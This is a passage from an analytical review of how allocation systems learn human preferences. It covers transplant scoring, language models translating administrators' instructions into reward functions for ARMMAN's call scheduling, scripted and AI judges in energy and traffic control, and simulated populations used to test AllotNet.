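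Transplant policy already contains such considerations. In the lung survey, participants gave 11% of the weight to priority for past organ donors. Some supporters may hope to encourage donation, which is a result, but others may think that donors have earned priority. None of the six heart measures covers past donation. People also want a policy to ignore some reasons for priority. Freedman and colleagues found that most of their respondents did not accept race as a basis for priority. An optimiser that scores policies only by their totals could use race, or something closely correlated with it, if doing so improved the totals.

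How the system reaches its decisions can matter to patients too. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* points out that a composite score makes it clearer how the attributes are weighed against each other. A patient who doesn't receive an organ can then see which points she lacked. A neural network trained to imitate an optimal allocation doesn't provide this breakdown, even if it serves patients better on average.

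Adding more measures solves part of the problem. Planners could include the transplant rate for past donors, but the optimiser would then trade it off against life-years. Where people see a duty as binding, a fixed rule represents it better, and the optimiser can search for the best results within that rule. The heart simulator already treats medical compatibility and a limit of 1,000 nautical miles between donor and patient this way. To find out which moral rules to add, designers would have to ask people how the system may treat individual patients, as well as which totals they prefer.

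## Turning written instructions into reward functions

An administrator could write a sentence such as "prioritise low-income beneficiaries" instead of answering dozens of comparison questions. A language model translates the sentence into a reward function, and a planner optimises a policy against it. The main studies of this idea come from Milind Tambe's group at Harvard University and share a test case.

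ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers in low-income communities. The messages average just under two minutes, and some women stop listening. Health workers phone women to re-engage them, but there are far more women than they can reach. Everyone gets the automated messages and anyone can request a call, so the allocation policy only decides who gets the extra calls that health workers initiate.

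### Whom to telephone

This is a restless bandit, the allocation model with a single resource and a yes-or-no choice for each person. A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listened to more than 30 seconds of a message, and as not engaged otherwise. The planner can call at most K women each week. The bandit is "restless" because a woman's state can change even when nobody calls her.

Exact planning is impractical for thousands of women, so planners often use the Whittle index, which gives each woman a number based on her current state. Suppose the planner received an extra reward, called a subsidy, for every week in which it didn't call a particular woman. Her Whittle index is the subsidy at which calling her and not calling her are equally good, so it is large when a call would help her a lot. Each week the planner computes every woman's index and calls the K women with the highest.

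Suppose Asha has a 20% chance of being engaged next week without a call and a 50% chance with one, while Bina's chances are 70% and 80%. For simplicity, assume these chances don't depend on whether they are engaged this week. Each engaged week is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Asha's index is 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.27 and Bina's is 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.09, so Asha gets the call. In a fuller model, a call's effect can last for several weeks, and the index includes the effect in those later weeks too.

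The reward function can encode an instruction. If an engaged week of Bina's is worth w instead of 1, her index becomes 0.09 × w, which exceeds Asha's only when w is greater than 3. A 20% bonus is therefore too small to change who gets the call, while a weight of 4 gives it to Bina and reduces the expected gain from 0.3 engaged weeks to 0.1.

ARMMAN has used restless bandits in its programme, with a fixed reward of 1 for an engaged week and 0 otherwise. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports, citing earlier field studies, that such policies can cut drops in engagement by about 30%. If 1,000 women would otherwise have stopped listening, about 700 would still stop. The figure measures listening rather than health, and the deployed policies did not learn anyone's preferences. Researchers have tested the rewards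 written by language models only in simulation.

### From a sentence to a line of code

Behari and colleagues wanted ARMMAN to be able to change its priorities, for instance when it moves into a new region, without a programmer redesigning the reward. Their Decision-Language Model works in a loop:

1. **Proposal.** The language model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the instruction, a list of each woman's recorded features and directions for writing the code. The features include age group, education, language, income bracket, preferred call time and who owns the phone. The model returns a reward function as one line of Python.
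2. **Simulation.** A planner learns a policy for that reward in a simulated population. The simulation takes its transition probabilities from ARMMAN's records of 7,668 women over seven weeks in 2022.
3. **Summary.** A program adds up the engaged weeks under the policy and reports what share of them came from each age group, income bracket and so on.
4. **Selection.** The language model reads the summaries and picks the candidate that best fits the instruction. The winner goes into the next prompt as an example, and the loop starts again.

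In the experiments, the loop ran for two rounds with two candidates per round. When the instruction was to slightly favour the oldest women, those aged 51 to 60 accounted for 28.2% of engaged weeks under one candidate and 31.7% under another, and the language model chose the candidate with the higher share.

These shares can mislead the language model, because a group's share can rise even when the group gains nothing. Suppose the oldest women have 20 of 100 engaged weeks. If a policy reduces the younger women's engaged weeks by 20 and does nothing for the oldest, the oldest women's share rises from 20% to 25%. Including the number of engaged weeks in each group as well would fix this.

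Behari and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can in principle find good weights by trying larger and smaller values. The proof constructs such a network and assumes that this network can reliably detect when weights improve. It doesn't show that Gemini searches this way.

### Testing the code against a reference

To test the method, Behari and colleagues wrote 16 instructions and, for each, a reference reward that represented what the instruction meant. The language model did not see these references. The score was

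(R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random)

where R is the reference reward that a policy earns. Calling women at random scores 0, and a policy trained on the reference itself scores 1. The full method averaged 0.93 (0.92 in the appendix) and reached at least 0.9 on 11 of the 16 instructions. Without the selection loop the average was 0.87, and the old fixed reward scored 0.57. The loop significantly improved the result for eight instructions. For three others the score fell by 0.04 or more, including one where the first attempt had already matched the reference.

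How much these scores mean depends on the reference rewards. For the instruction "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution," the reference reward is 0.1 for any engaged woman plus 2 if she is in the oldest group. An engaged week therefore counts 21 times as much for a woman of 51 as for a woman of 50. In a published example, the language model's first attempt gave the oldest a weight of 1.0 and everyone else 0.6. After the loop, the weights were 1.2 and 1.0. Most people would probably say these final weights come closest to "slightly". In the example with Asha and Bina, the final weights would leave the call with Asha, while the reference would give it to Bina if she were in the oldest group.

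All 16 references use the same two weights, 0.1 and 2. A sample prompt in the paper includes a worked answer with these weights, so a language model could have matched them by copying. The test is therefore better evidence that the model can identify the right group than that it can infer how strongly the administrator wants to favour that group.

Even the evidence on finding the group is mixed. For simple groups such as Hindi speakers, the model always included the right feature. For "women who do not own their own phone", only 11% of the features in its final code matched the reference, and it used only 17% of the features it should have. The policies still scored 0.97. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model may have used other features that correlate with the intended ones. These substitutes may be good enough in one population but could fail in another region, where ARMMAN would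 want to use the tool.

Other instructions have no single correct translation. One was to give a slight preference to women with "technical challenges" in reaching the phone. The reference reward function favours women whose phone belongs to their husband or family, while the model's first version also included illiterate women and those who prefer evening calls. Another instruction was to favour women who probably work early in the morning and late at night. Its reference selects those who want calls from 8:30 to 10:30 a.m. or 12:30 to 3:30 p.m., and it's hard to say whether a model that produces something different has made a mistake.

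### When a sentence makes two requests

The instruction "Prioritise low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries" contains two requests that compete for the same calls. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found in *Balancing Act* that the Decision-Language Model handled such instructions unpredictably. It sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes chose a reward function when another candidate was better for both groups. Their Social Choice Language Model still uses a language model to write candidate reward functions, but a separate component chooses among them using an explicit rule.

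They illustrate the problem with two features, A and B, that are each 0 or 1. The instruction is to prioritise people with A = 0 and people with B = 1. Two possible rewards are s(1 − A)B and s(1 − A) + sB, where s is 1 if the person is in the good state and 0 otherwise. In the good state, the four types of people earn the following rewards:

| Reward function | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 1 | A = 1, B = 0 |
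|---|---|---|---|---|
| s(1 − A)B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s(1 − A) + sB | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first function, "and" means that a person must meet both conditions, so helping somebody who meets only one has no value. The second function counts each condition separately, so people who meet both get twice the weight of people who meet one. Under both functions, people who meet neither condition have a Whittle index of zero, so they get help only if nobody with a positive index is left. An administrator who asked for priority may not have wanted to exclude anyone.

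The system chooses between such candidates in three stages. First, the language model writes four candidates in each of five rounds, 20 in all. Second, a scorer judges every candidate separately on each clause of the instruction. In the stronger version, the Decision-Language Model writes a reward for each clause on its own, and a simulation measures how much of that reward the candidate's policy earns compared with the default policy. In the cheaper version, a language model rates the fit from 1 to 5. Third, a social welfare function combines the clause scores and selects the winner. The user picks one of three rules:

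- Utilitarian: choose the candidate with the highest sum of scores.
- Nash: choose the candidate with the highest product of scores.
- Egalitarian: choose the candidate whose lowest score is highest.

Suppose three candidates improve the results of the two groups by these percentages:

| Candidate | People with A = 0 | People with B = 1 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 2 | **32** | 60 | 2 |
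| Second | 20 | 8 | 28 | **160** | 8 |
| Third | 12 | 11 | 23 | 132 | **11** |

Each rule picks a different candidate. The Nash rule works only with positive scores, because multiplying two losses would produce an apparent gain. Negative scores therefore have to be shifted or excluded first.

These rules come from the study of voting and fair division, but here the "voters" are the clauses of one person's instruction. An egalitarian choice therefore protects the clause with the lowest score, not the woman who is worst off. Each clause's score adds up results across many women, so a policy can score well on a clause while neglecting some members of the group.

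Errors in the scores can also lead to a worse choice. Verma and colleagues prove that if every score is within a factor α of its true value, the chosen candidate loses at most 1 − α² of the best achievable welfare. With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%. The bound is useful when the simulation is slightly noisy, but it's little help if the language model misinterpreted the clause, because the score could then be off by a large factor.

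### What counts as low income?

The main experiment simulated 2,100 women over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week. Each of the 12 instructions asked to prioritise two groups, such as women with low income and women with high education. The researchers used ARMMAN's data for each woman's features and her behaviour without calls, but they invented the effects of calling because the data contained few live calls.

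They then measured how the two groups' engagement changed compared with the default policy. In the table's first two columns, "low" and "high" mean the single lowest or highest category of a feature, but in the last column they mean the three lowest or highest.

| Method | Sum of the two changes | Smaller of the two changes | Sum, with three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt | −0.9% | −7.3% | −10.4% |
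| Decision-Language Model | 6.2% | −5.3% | −8.7% |
| Social Choice, utilitarian | 21.5% | 2.2% | −3.4% |
| Social Choice, Nash | 20.6% | 2.1% | −4.4% |
| Social Choice, egalitarian | 11.5% | 2.1% | −0.4% |

These results come from the simulation scorer. When a language model scored instead, the utilitarian rule reached a sum of only 8.7%, and the smaller change was −6.5%.

Separating the choice from the writing clearly helped on the first measure. Surprisingly, the egalitarian rule halved the total gain without improving the smaller of the two changes. One likely reason is that the system was optimising something slightly different from what the researchers measured. Its scores came from rewards the language model wrote for each clause, which could define "low income" more broadly than the lowest bracket. When the researchers counted two or three categories, the egalitarian rule did better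 than the utilitarian one on the smaller change.

More worryingly, the last column shows that if the administrator meant the three lowest income brackets, every method left the groups she named worse off, on balance, than if she had given no instruction. Verma and colleagues say the trends are very similar under the broader definitions. That is roughly true of how the methods rank, but not of whether the instruction helped. Finding out which brackets she meant would have taken one extra question.

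### The people the instruction leaves out

Because the number of calls is fixed, prioritising some women leaves fewer calls for others. In one example, Verma and colleagues instructed the Decision-Language Model to prioritise people with low income. Engagement rose among low-income women, as intended, but fell among highly educated women, which nobody had asked for. Income and education are correlated, so moving calls towards poorer women also moved them away from educated women.

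This shift probably comes partly from how the researchers simulated the data. In all three versions, they made calls more effective for older and better-educated women. The default policy maximises total engagement, so it tends to favour educated women, and an instruction that overrides it is likely to reduce the number of calls they receive. The example shows how such a shift can arise, but not how large it would be in ARMMAN's real programme.

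Verma and colleagues let the user add clauses such as "do not change the distribution for education". They score these clauses with the earth mover's distance, which measures how much engagement would have to move between groups to turn one distribution into the other. In tests with one or two priorities, adding the clauses reduced the average shift from 0.316 to 0.099 and raised the gain for the prioritised groups from 13.1% to 15.4%. Adding a goal shouldn't improve results on the original one if the scores are accurate, so the rise probably reflects noise in the scores or in the test. Putting the same request into the prompt of the Decision-Language Model hardly reduced the shift (from 0.302 to 0.276) and eliminated its 6.8% gain for the prioritised groups.

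A similar clause can limit the loss of total engagement. When the user asked the Social Choice Language Model only to prioritise certain groups, total engagement fell by 5.4%. Also asking for high total engagement reduced that loss to 3.9%, but it cut the gain for the prioritised groups from 13.1% to 8.9%.

The distance measures the size of a shift, but whether the shift is a problem is a moral question. An administrator who wants to help poor women may be happy for university graduates to get fewer calls, but less happy if poor women who live in another area or speak another language lose calls. The extra clauses prevent shifts only in features that somebody has recorded and thought to include, so she needs to see who loses calls before she can decide which shifts to prevent.

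### Keeping the old objective

Xiong and Tambe (2026), in *VORTEX*, object to replacing the reward altogether. An organisation may have spent years developing its objective, and a policy trained on a newly written reward is not guaranteed to still perform well on that objective. Their system keeps the original reward and asks the language model only for a bonus to add to it. After each round, a program compares the new policy with the previous one on total reward and on each group's share of the calls. It then adds a written summary of the comparison to the next prompt, for example that coverage of low-income women rose while total engagement fell.

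To change the policy, the bonus has to depend on whether the woman gets a call or on how she responds, but the formula in the paper makes it depend only on her features. If Bina earned a bonus every week whatever the planner did, the planner would have no more reason to call her than before, and the policy would stay the same. The experiment code presumably attached the bonus to the calls, since the results changed considerably.

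The simulation had 800 mothers, half of them low-income, and the planner could call 400 in each round, compared with one call for every ten women in the previous study. Low-income women received 22% of calls with the original reward and 75% with a bonus for low income. Xiong and Tambe present this as a successful correction, although their sample instruction asks the planner to "slightly prefer" such groups. Allocating calls in proportion to the population would have given low-income women 50%.

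In a comparison over five rounds, VORTEX steadily raised the share of calls to low-income women and kept total reward fairly stable, while the Decision-Language Model's results fluctuated and its total reward collapsed in one round. The main comparison covers only this preference. Xiong and Tambe prove that the process converges to a policy that can't do better on one goal without doing worse on the other. The proof assumes that the verbal feedback points, on average, in roughly the right direction, and this assumption is the part of the method that most needs testing.

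VORTEX also differs from the earlier systems in measuring success by how many calls a group gets, rather than how often its members are engaged. If calls do little for a group, a policy can give it more calls without making its members much more engaged. This is the means-and-ends problem from the previous section, and an administrator's instruction to "prioritise" a group could refer to either measure.

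### Training a language model to write better rewards

The systems described so far use a general-purpose language model without further training. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, instead train one for the task with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The prompt is the administrator's instruction, and each response is a reward function. A Whittle index policy still decides whom to call. Because this policy can account for later weeks and changes in the budget, the method avoids the main objection to using DPO for allocation directly.

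The comparisons in the training data came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rather than from health workers. For each of 190 instructions, the model proposed 20 reward functions. The researchers simulated the results, sampled 50 pairs per instruction and had the model judge each pair ten times, which produced 9,500 comparisons. Researchers have also tried this kind of AI feedback in traffic control.

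The method repeats each judgement to see how sure the judge is, so that it can avoid learning too much from weak majorities. Let q be the share of votes for the first reward function. During training, the method replaces q with the least favourable value within a distance of √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ sets how cautious the method is. With ρ = 0.1 and six votes out of ten, the distance is 0.15. If the model already favours the first function, training treats its support as 45% instead of 60%, which pushes the model back towards uncertainty. With nine votes out of ten, support falls only to about 80%, and a unanimous vote does not change.

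Kim and colleagues tested the trained models by having GPT-4o-mini compare the resulting policies with those from the training data. With the original labels, ordinary DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and the cautious version won 35.3%. After the researchers added 30% label noise to the training data, ordinary DPO won 45.0% and the cautious version won 63.9%. Caution can explain why a method suffers less from noise, but not why its win rate nearly doubles when the labels get worse. The result may therefore reflect the instability of the test more than the effect of the method.

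For the instruction "prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries", ordinary DPO trained on noisy labels produced a reward function that gave extra points for low education and low income. The cautious version dropped income but kept the points for low education. Kim and colleagues explain that both traits can be indirect signs of youth. Still, an administrator who wrote about age might not expect a woman's schooling to affect whether she gets a call.

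Language models can also write the decision rules directly, instead of writing a reward function. Researchers have tried this for heat alerts, where officials have a limited number of warnings and must decide on which hot days to issue them.

### Is an instruction human feedback?

In the methods of the previous sections, people respond to two patients, two sets of results or two clips of a robot. An administrator writes an instruction before there is anything to respond to. In the Decision-Language Model, this instruction is the only human input, and the language model does all the judging afterwards. The instruction is therefore closer to a hand-written objective that a model translates automatically than to feedback. It becomes feedback if the administrator sees what the policy does and then changes the instruction.

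*PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that would make this possible. A health worker types a preference, a language model searches for a matching reward, and the screen shows how the new policy changes results for different demographic groups. Someone who asks to prioritise low-income women could see the loss for educated women and decide whether to accept it. The published demonstration simulates the tool's use in a large mobile health programme in India.

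Instructions have a clear advantage in speed. The participants in the heart transplant study answered about 40 questions each to determine six weights. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues generated 20 candidates for each of 18 instructions in about three hours on an ordinary computer, or ten minutes per instruction. The administrator only had to write a sentence, and she can write a new one when her priorities change.

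The resulting code is easier to inspect than a neural network, and inspection can catch mistakes. In one published example, the instruction is to focus on young mothers, but the language model returns a reward for feature number 7, which the accompanying list defines as having completed sixth to ninth grade. The researchers may have introduced the error when they prepared the example, since number 7 was the youngest age group in the list used for the Decision-Language Model. Either way, an administrator would notice the error only if the tool displayed "completed grades 6–9" instead of a number.

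An administrator can't easily tell from a reward function's code what effect it will have. Whether a weight of 2 changes three calls or three hundred depends on how the women respond to calls and how many calls are available. The written instruction doesn't determine the weight either. Asking people to compare options is slower, but it forces them to say how much they would give up and shows them which person or group loses. An administrator who chooses between two patients knows whom she has turned down, whereas she can write "prioritise low-income beneficiaries" without identifying who will lose out. Researchers can also hold back some of the comparison answers to check the fitted reward, which they can't do with a single written instruction.

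No health worker judged the policies in the experiments described here. Behari and colleagues worked with ARMMAN to make their instructions realistic, but measured success against reference rewards. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues used totals for demographic groups, as did Xiong and Tambe, and Kim and colleagues used a language model's verdicts. Behari and colleagues gave all their instructions in English and say that the method needs testing in Indian languages. They expect health experts to monitor the results for each group and step in when a policy goes wrong, but the experiments don't test whether experts would notice.

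A better test could combine instructions with comparisons of outcomes. The language model would write 20 candidate rewards, as it does now, and the simulator would work out the results of each. A health worker would then compare a few of the resulting policies, with the losses shown as clearly as the gains, and her answers would be used to choose the reward. Because the list of candidates is short and fixed, she might need to answer only about ten questions, as in the study of critical-care beds. The researchers could then ask her whether she prefers the policy chosen this way to the one the language model would have picked.

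## When simulated or machine judges replace people

Kim and colleagues' comparisons came from a language model, not from health workers. Many other studies of operational decisions also replace human feedback with one of three substitutes. A scripted judge is a program that computes each answer from a reward function the researchers already know. With AI feedback, a language model reads descriptions of two options and labels one as better. A planted population is a large group of simulated respondents whose values the researchers chose in advance. Each substitute is useful for testing a method, but its answers are evidence of what people want only if someone has compared them with people's own answers.

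### Scripted judges

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) used a scripted judge to train a controller for a simulated energy store. At each step the controller decides how much energy to store or release, given the current charge, renewable supply, demand and market price. It should spend little on electricity and discharge rarely, because discharging wears out the equipment. The judge compares two ten-step stretches of operation and picks the one with the lower weighted sum of costs and discharges.

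Suppose one stretch costs 10 and has two discharges, while another costs 7 and has six. With equal weights, the penalties are 6 and 6.5, so the judge picks the first. With weights of 0.7 for cost and 0.3 for discharges, the penalties are 7.6 and 6.7, so the judge picks the second. The judge repeats this comparison under many weights, which lets the method learn a single policy that operators can adjust later by entering new weights.

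A human operator would struggle with this question because she would have to compare two stretches as if cost had a weight of exactly 0.7. Comparisons are meant to free her from working with such numbers. Each round of feedback also takes 3,000 labels (300 pairs under ten sets of weights), more than twice as many as the 26 participants in the heart transplant study gave in total. Mu and colleagues assume a judge who can answer for any pair and any weights without contradiction, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may not hold in practice.

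They also tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway. On both tasks, it achieved a higher average score across weights than a program trained directly on the true reward. Mu and colleagues suggest that preferences guide learning more flexibly, for instance by ranking safe overtaking above aggressive overtaking. But a formula for speed, lane position and collisions produced the labels, rather than people, so the labels can't contain information that the formula lacks. Perhaps the learned reward was easier to optimise, since on the highway the program trained on the true reward improved at first, then got much worse and recovered slowly. That would be a useful result about training, but it wouldn't show that operators' preferences lead to better energy management.

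Scripted judges work well for testing algorithms. Researchers know the right answer, so they can measure how close a learned policy comes to it, how many comparisons the algorithm needs and how much a given error rate worsens the result. But a scripted test can't show whether people could answer the questions, or whether the judge's formula describes what people want.

### Do people answer like the script?

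Some studies of games and simulated robots have used both human and scripted judges. In the robot tasks from the first section, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. On one walking task, however, human answers did considerably better, apparently because the team had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, a hint the learner did not get from the true reward.

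*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that people did worse than scripted judges, partly because they mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Errors at this rate made little difference in most games but seriously reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. In *MENTOR* (2024), human and scripted labels disagreed 10% to 20% of the time, yet programs trained on either set of labels learned at similar speeds in two simulated tasks. The paper concludes that scripted labels could replace human ones in its other experiments.

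For allocation, which cases people and a scripted judge disagree on matters more than how often they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 15 of 100 pairs of patients. If the 15 are random slips, collecting more answers will mostly average them out. If all 15 are pairs in which one patient has a disability, the learned reward will treat disabled patients differently from how people would, however many scripted answers the researchers collect. The overall disagreement rate is 15% in both cases, so researchers can't use it to tell them apart.

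*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three ways in which its scripted labels differ from realistic human ones. People give fewer and simpler answers, such as a ranking instead of a number, and they make mistakes. Its experiments add random errors to the scripted labels to make them more realistic. On this view, people are a less reliable source of the same information. That is reasonable in an Atari game, where the score defines success. But in heart allocation, a person who disagrees with the formula may have noticed something it leaves out.

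### A language model at the junction

Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained a controller for the traffic lights at one simulated four-way junction. The scarce resource is green time. Every five seconds the controller chooses which of four movements may go, such as north–south traffic turning left. People took part only by writing the instructions before training. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, supplied every label, in four steps:

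1. A program turns two scenes from the simulation into text that gives the current light, the traffic and queue in each lane, the number of vehicles that got through and the carbon dioxide they emitted.
2. The language model assesses each scene separately against the goals in the instruction.
3. It compares the two and answers 1 or 2 for the better scene, or 0 if it is unsure or sees no difference.
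4. The system discards the zeros, fits a Bradley–Terry reward to the remaining labels and trains the controller on that reward.

The system repeats these steps as the controller improves. To get more out of each label, it trains three reward models and asks about the pairs on which they disagree most. A run used about 20,000 labels, and the system discarded 44% of them on average. Zhao and colleagues put the cost at 10 to 20 US cents for one to two million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is 50 to 100 tokens per label, too few for even one of the scene descriptions in the paper's example, so the true cost was probably higher. It would still be tiny compared with the cost of paying people for 20,000 judgements.

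In the first experiment, the instruction was to reduce emissions with little or no loss of traffic flow. The resulting controller did better than controllers trained only on flow or only on emissions. It let through about as many vehicles as a controller with a hand-weighted reward but emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide (about 65 grams per second, compared with about 60 for the hand-weighted controller). The researchers had chosen the hand-set weights by trying nine settings and inspecting the simulated traffic, a search that AI feedback made unnecessary. They still had to decide what to measure, because the descriptions already contained the flow and emission figures. The language model's feedback determined only how to trade one off against the other.

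The discarded labels may have contained useful information about this trade-off. When a judge finds two scenes equally good, the judge values the extra vehicles in one about as much as the lower emissions in the other. But a 0 can also mean that the judge is unsure, so the system can't treat these answers as ties. A separate answer for ties, like the one Christiano and colleagues offered, would avoid this problem.

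Scene length could also affect the labels. The published example covers five seconds, and changing the lights inserts two seconds of yellow, so a scene just after a change may look worse even if the change is about to clear a long queue. Trinity College Dublin's *Trajectory-Level Preference Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, an undated student project, aims to test whether comparing longer sequences of decisions produces better controllers than the current single-step approach.

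A second experiment, with equally heavy traffic from all four sides, tested whether the wording of the instruction changes who gets through. An instruction to balance the two directions gave each about half of the throughput. An instruction to prioritise north–south traffic because of buses raised that direction's share to 58%, and one to ensure high north–south throughput because of possible emergency vehicles raised it to 77%.

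The controller clearly responds to the wording, but the shares don't show how much the other drivers lose. About 1,400 vehicles an hour arrive in each direction. Even if every north–south vehicle got through, a 77% share would mean that only about 420 east–west vehicles an hour did too, leaving the other 980 stuck. The scene descriptions also don't show whether an ambulance is present, so the controller favours the north–south road all the time. A traffic supervisor who mentioned emergency vehicles might have wanted the signals interrupted only briefly when one arrived.

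Zhao and colleagues measured their results in vehicles and grams rather than by a language model's judgements. Their experiments therefore show that AI feedback can turn a sentence into a working controller, at least at one simulated junction, but not that a traffic engineer would agree with the model's labels. Engineers could check this by labelling 200 of the same pairs without seeing the model's answers. If they agreed with the model on 80% of the pairs, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. The check should also measure how often two engineers agree with each other, because the model can't be expected to match both when they disagree.

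Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Mu and colleagues collected labels from anyone who runs a road network or an energy system. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* does use human preferences to make simulated traffic more realistic for testing self-driving cars, but the people judge what real traffic looks like rather than who should have to wait.

### Language models on triage and kidneys

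Medical triage, deciding which patients to treat first, is closer to the allocation problems in the earlier sections. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the triage choices of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced with those of one expert clinician on pairs of simulated patients. He then used prompts to try to bring each model closer to the clinician's preferences. The results varied widely between models and prompting methods, and some models that initially matched the clinician well did worse afterwards.

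Small changes in the target preferences also led to large changes in how the models ranked. A hospital therefore can't assume that the language model that does best in a test against one doctor will also be best for a colleague with slightly different priorities. The study used only one clinician, so we can't know from it whether another clinician would have been closer to her preferences than the models were.

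Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, start from the fact that experts disagree. They labelled 62 triage scenarios with six attributes that can guide a decision, including fairness and moral desert (giving people what they deserve), and used prompts to make open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral decide according to a chosen attribute. This tests whether a model can follow a stated principle, but somebody still has to decide which principle a hospital should follow and how much weight to give it when it conflicts with others. Both studies used models that have since been replaced, so their results are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. The methods still apply, and any new model would need the same checks before it supplied labels.

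Even a language model that agrees with the majority on every question can produce the wrong reward. Suppose 60% of people would treat a younger patient before an older one who is equally ill, and 95% would treat a sicker patient before a healthier one of the same age. The Bradley–Terry model turns these percentages into score differences of 0.41 for age and 2.94 for illness, so illness counts about seven times as much as age. Now suppose a language model gives the majority answer to both questions 95% of the time. Both differences become 2.94. For a choice between an older, sicker patient and a younger, healthier one, the reward fitted to people's answers predicts that 93% would choose the sicker patient, while the reward fitted to the language model's answers rates the two patients as equal.

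A language model's labels therefore need to reproduce both the majority's choice and how divided people are, including cases where people would rather not choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) includes indecision in its comparison of language models and people in kidney allocation. Researchers can also have a language model extract preference labels from hospital discharge summaries, which at least ties its answers to the care real patients received.

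### A population with planted values

When a model fitted to real people's answers gives urgency more weight than fairness, researchers can test how well it predicts further choices, but they can't directly check whether those weights are right. With a planted population, researchers know the right values because they choose them for simulated people. They then generate answers from those values and check whether the model recovers them.

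*AllotNet* (Nowak, November 2026), a single-author preprint, does this for humanitarian aid. The model is designed for Allot, a survey in six languages with 27 dilemmas about who should receive aid when the budget can't cover everyone. Participants can choose a recipient and, in some dilemmas, split the money or refuse all the candidates. AllotNet scores each option on seven ethical criteria, which Nowak does not name, to avoid influencing future participants. It has eight sets of weights, which it mixes for each participant based on details such as language, country and time taken to answer. A small neural network then corrects the scores.

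The planted population has eight moral types spread over five regional groups. Nowak also built in biases, including a tendency to favour people like oneself. The simulated participants produced 104 million responses, 98 million of them usable, and the training program never saw the planted values. Nowak fixed sixteen checks beforehand:

- Eight test whether the model recovers the population's values. It ranked the seven criteria in exactly the planted order. When the team compared its groups of respondents with the planted types, the match scored 0.671 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect; the pass mark was 0.25.
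- Seven test the parts that assess households, predict the effects of aid and plan how to spend a budget. The planner achieved 99.4% of the welfare that the same search method reached when it knew the simulated effects exactly.
- The last repeats the first eight on a later version of the model.

AllotNet passed all sixteen, although Nowak says that two are weaker than their titles suggest. The first is supposed to show that one group of survey sessions gives better estimates than another, but it can be passed even if the estimates are slightly worse, and the result showed no real difference. In the second, the share of completed sessions missed its design target but fell within a wider permitted range.

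These results are good evidence that the software can find the patterns it was built to find. But the test is fairly easy, because the simulated people score options with weighted sums and mostly choose with the kind of random noise the model assumes. The model also has as many sets of weights as there are planted types. Real participants may follow rules that no weighted sum can express, such as never leaving a child without food. A harder test would include some simulated people who follow such rules and check how well the model fits their answers.

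A planted test can also miss a mistake that the model and the answer key share. AllotNet's planner counts welfare per household, so meeting a given proportion of need counts the same for eight adults as for two. But the eight adults need about 3.2 times as much money, before fixed costs, so the planner tends to put large families at a disadvantage. Nowak points this out, but the planner check could not have caught it because the benchmark of perfect knowledge measures welfare in the same way.

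Nowak also applied the model, with the same invented values, to surveys of real households in Somalia, Bangladesh, Libya and Colombia. Its ranking of households by need agreed fairly well with a standard measure of food consumption, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.80, except in Libya, where the correlation was 0.29. Some of this agreement arises because food consumption is one of the model's inputs and because Nowak changed how the model weights unreliable data after seeing the first results on the same surveys.

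AllotNet has not used any real preferences so far. The survey collected 206 responses from 12 people before launch, but Nowak excluded them as internal testing. He says the checks show "nothing about human values". The planted values and the survey's scoring will stay secret until August 2030, which avoids influencing future participants but also prevents outsiders from repeating the checks before then.

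The real survey will also be far smaller than the simulated one. Nowak expects several thousand comparisons from each subgroup of participants. Under one rule of thumb he cites, a neural choice model needs at least 50 observations per weight. AllotNet's correction network alone has 2,353 weights, so it would need about 118,000. Nowak has therefore registered a second model for comparison, a hierarchical Bayesian mixed logit. This established method for small samples estimates each person's preference weights partly from other people's answers.

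## Inferring preferences from clinicians' records

Doctors on busy wards have little time to compare pairs of hypothetical patients, but hospital databases already record whom they admitted, what doses they gave and which computer recommendations they rejected. Several research groups have tried to learn rewards from these records, which would give them expert feedback without extra work for the doctors.

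The idea comes from economics, where a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses rather than from what she says. Somebody who buys apples when pears cost the same presumably prefers apples. The same inference works for a doctor's decision only if four things are true:

- She had a real choice.
- She knew what the options were.
- She was competent to judge them.
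- She acted on the goal that the model assumes, such as the patient's health, and not on something else, such as the clinic's income.

Unlike a survey respondent, who sees both options and can pick either, a clinician may have been unaware of one option or unable to choose it, and the hospital record rarely shows whether this was the case.

### Inferring goals from treatment

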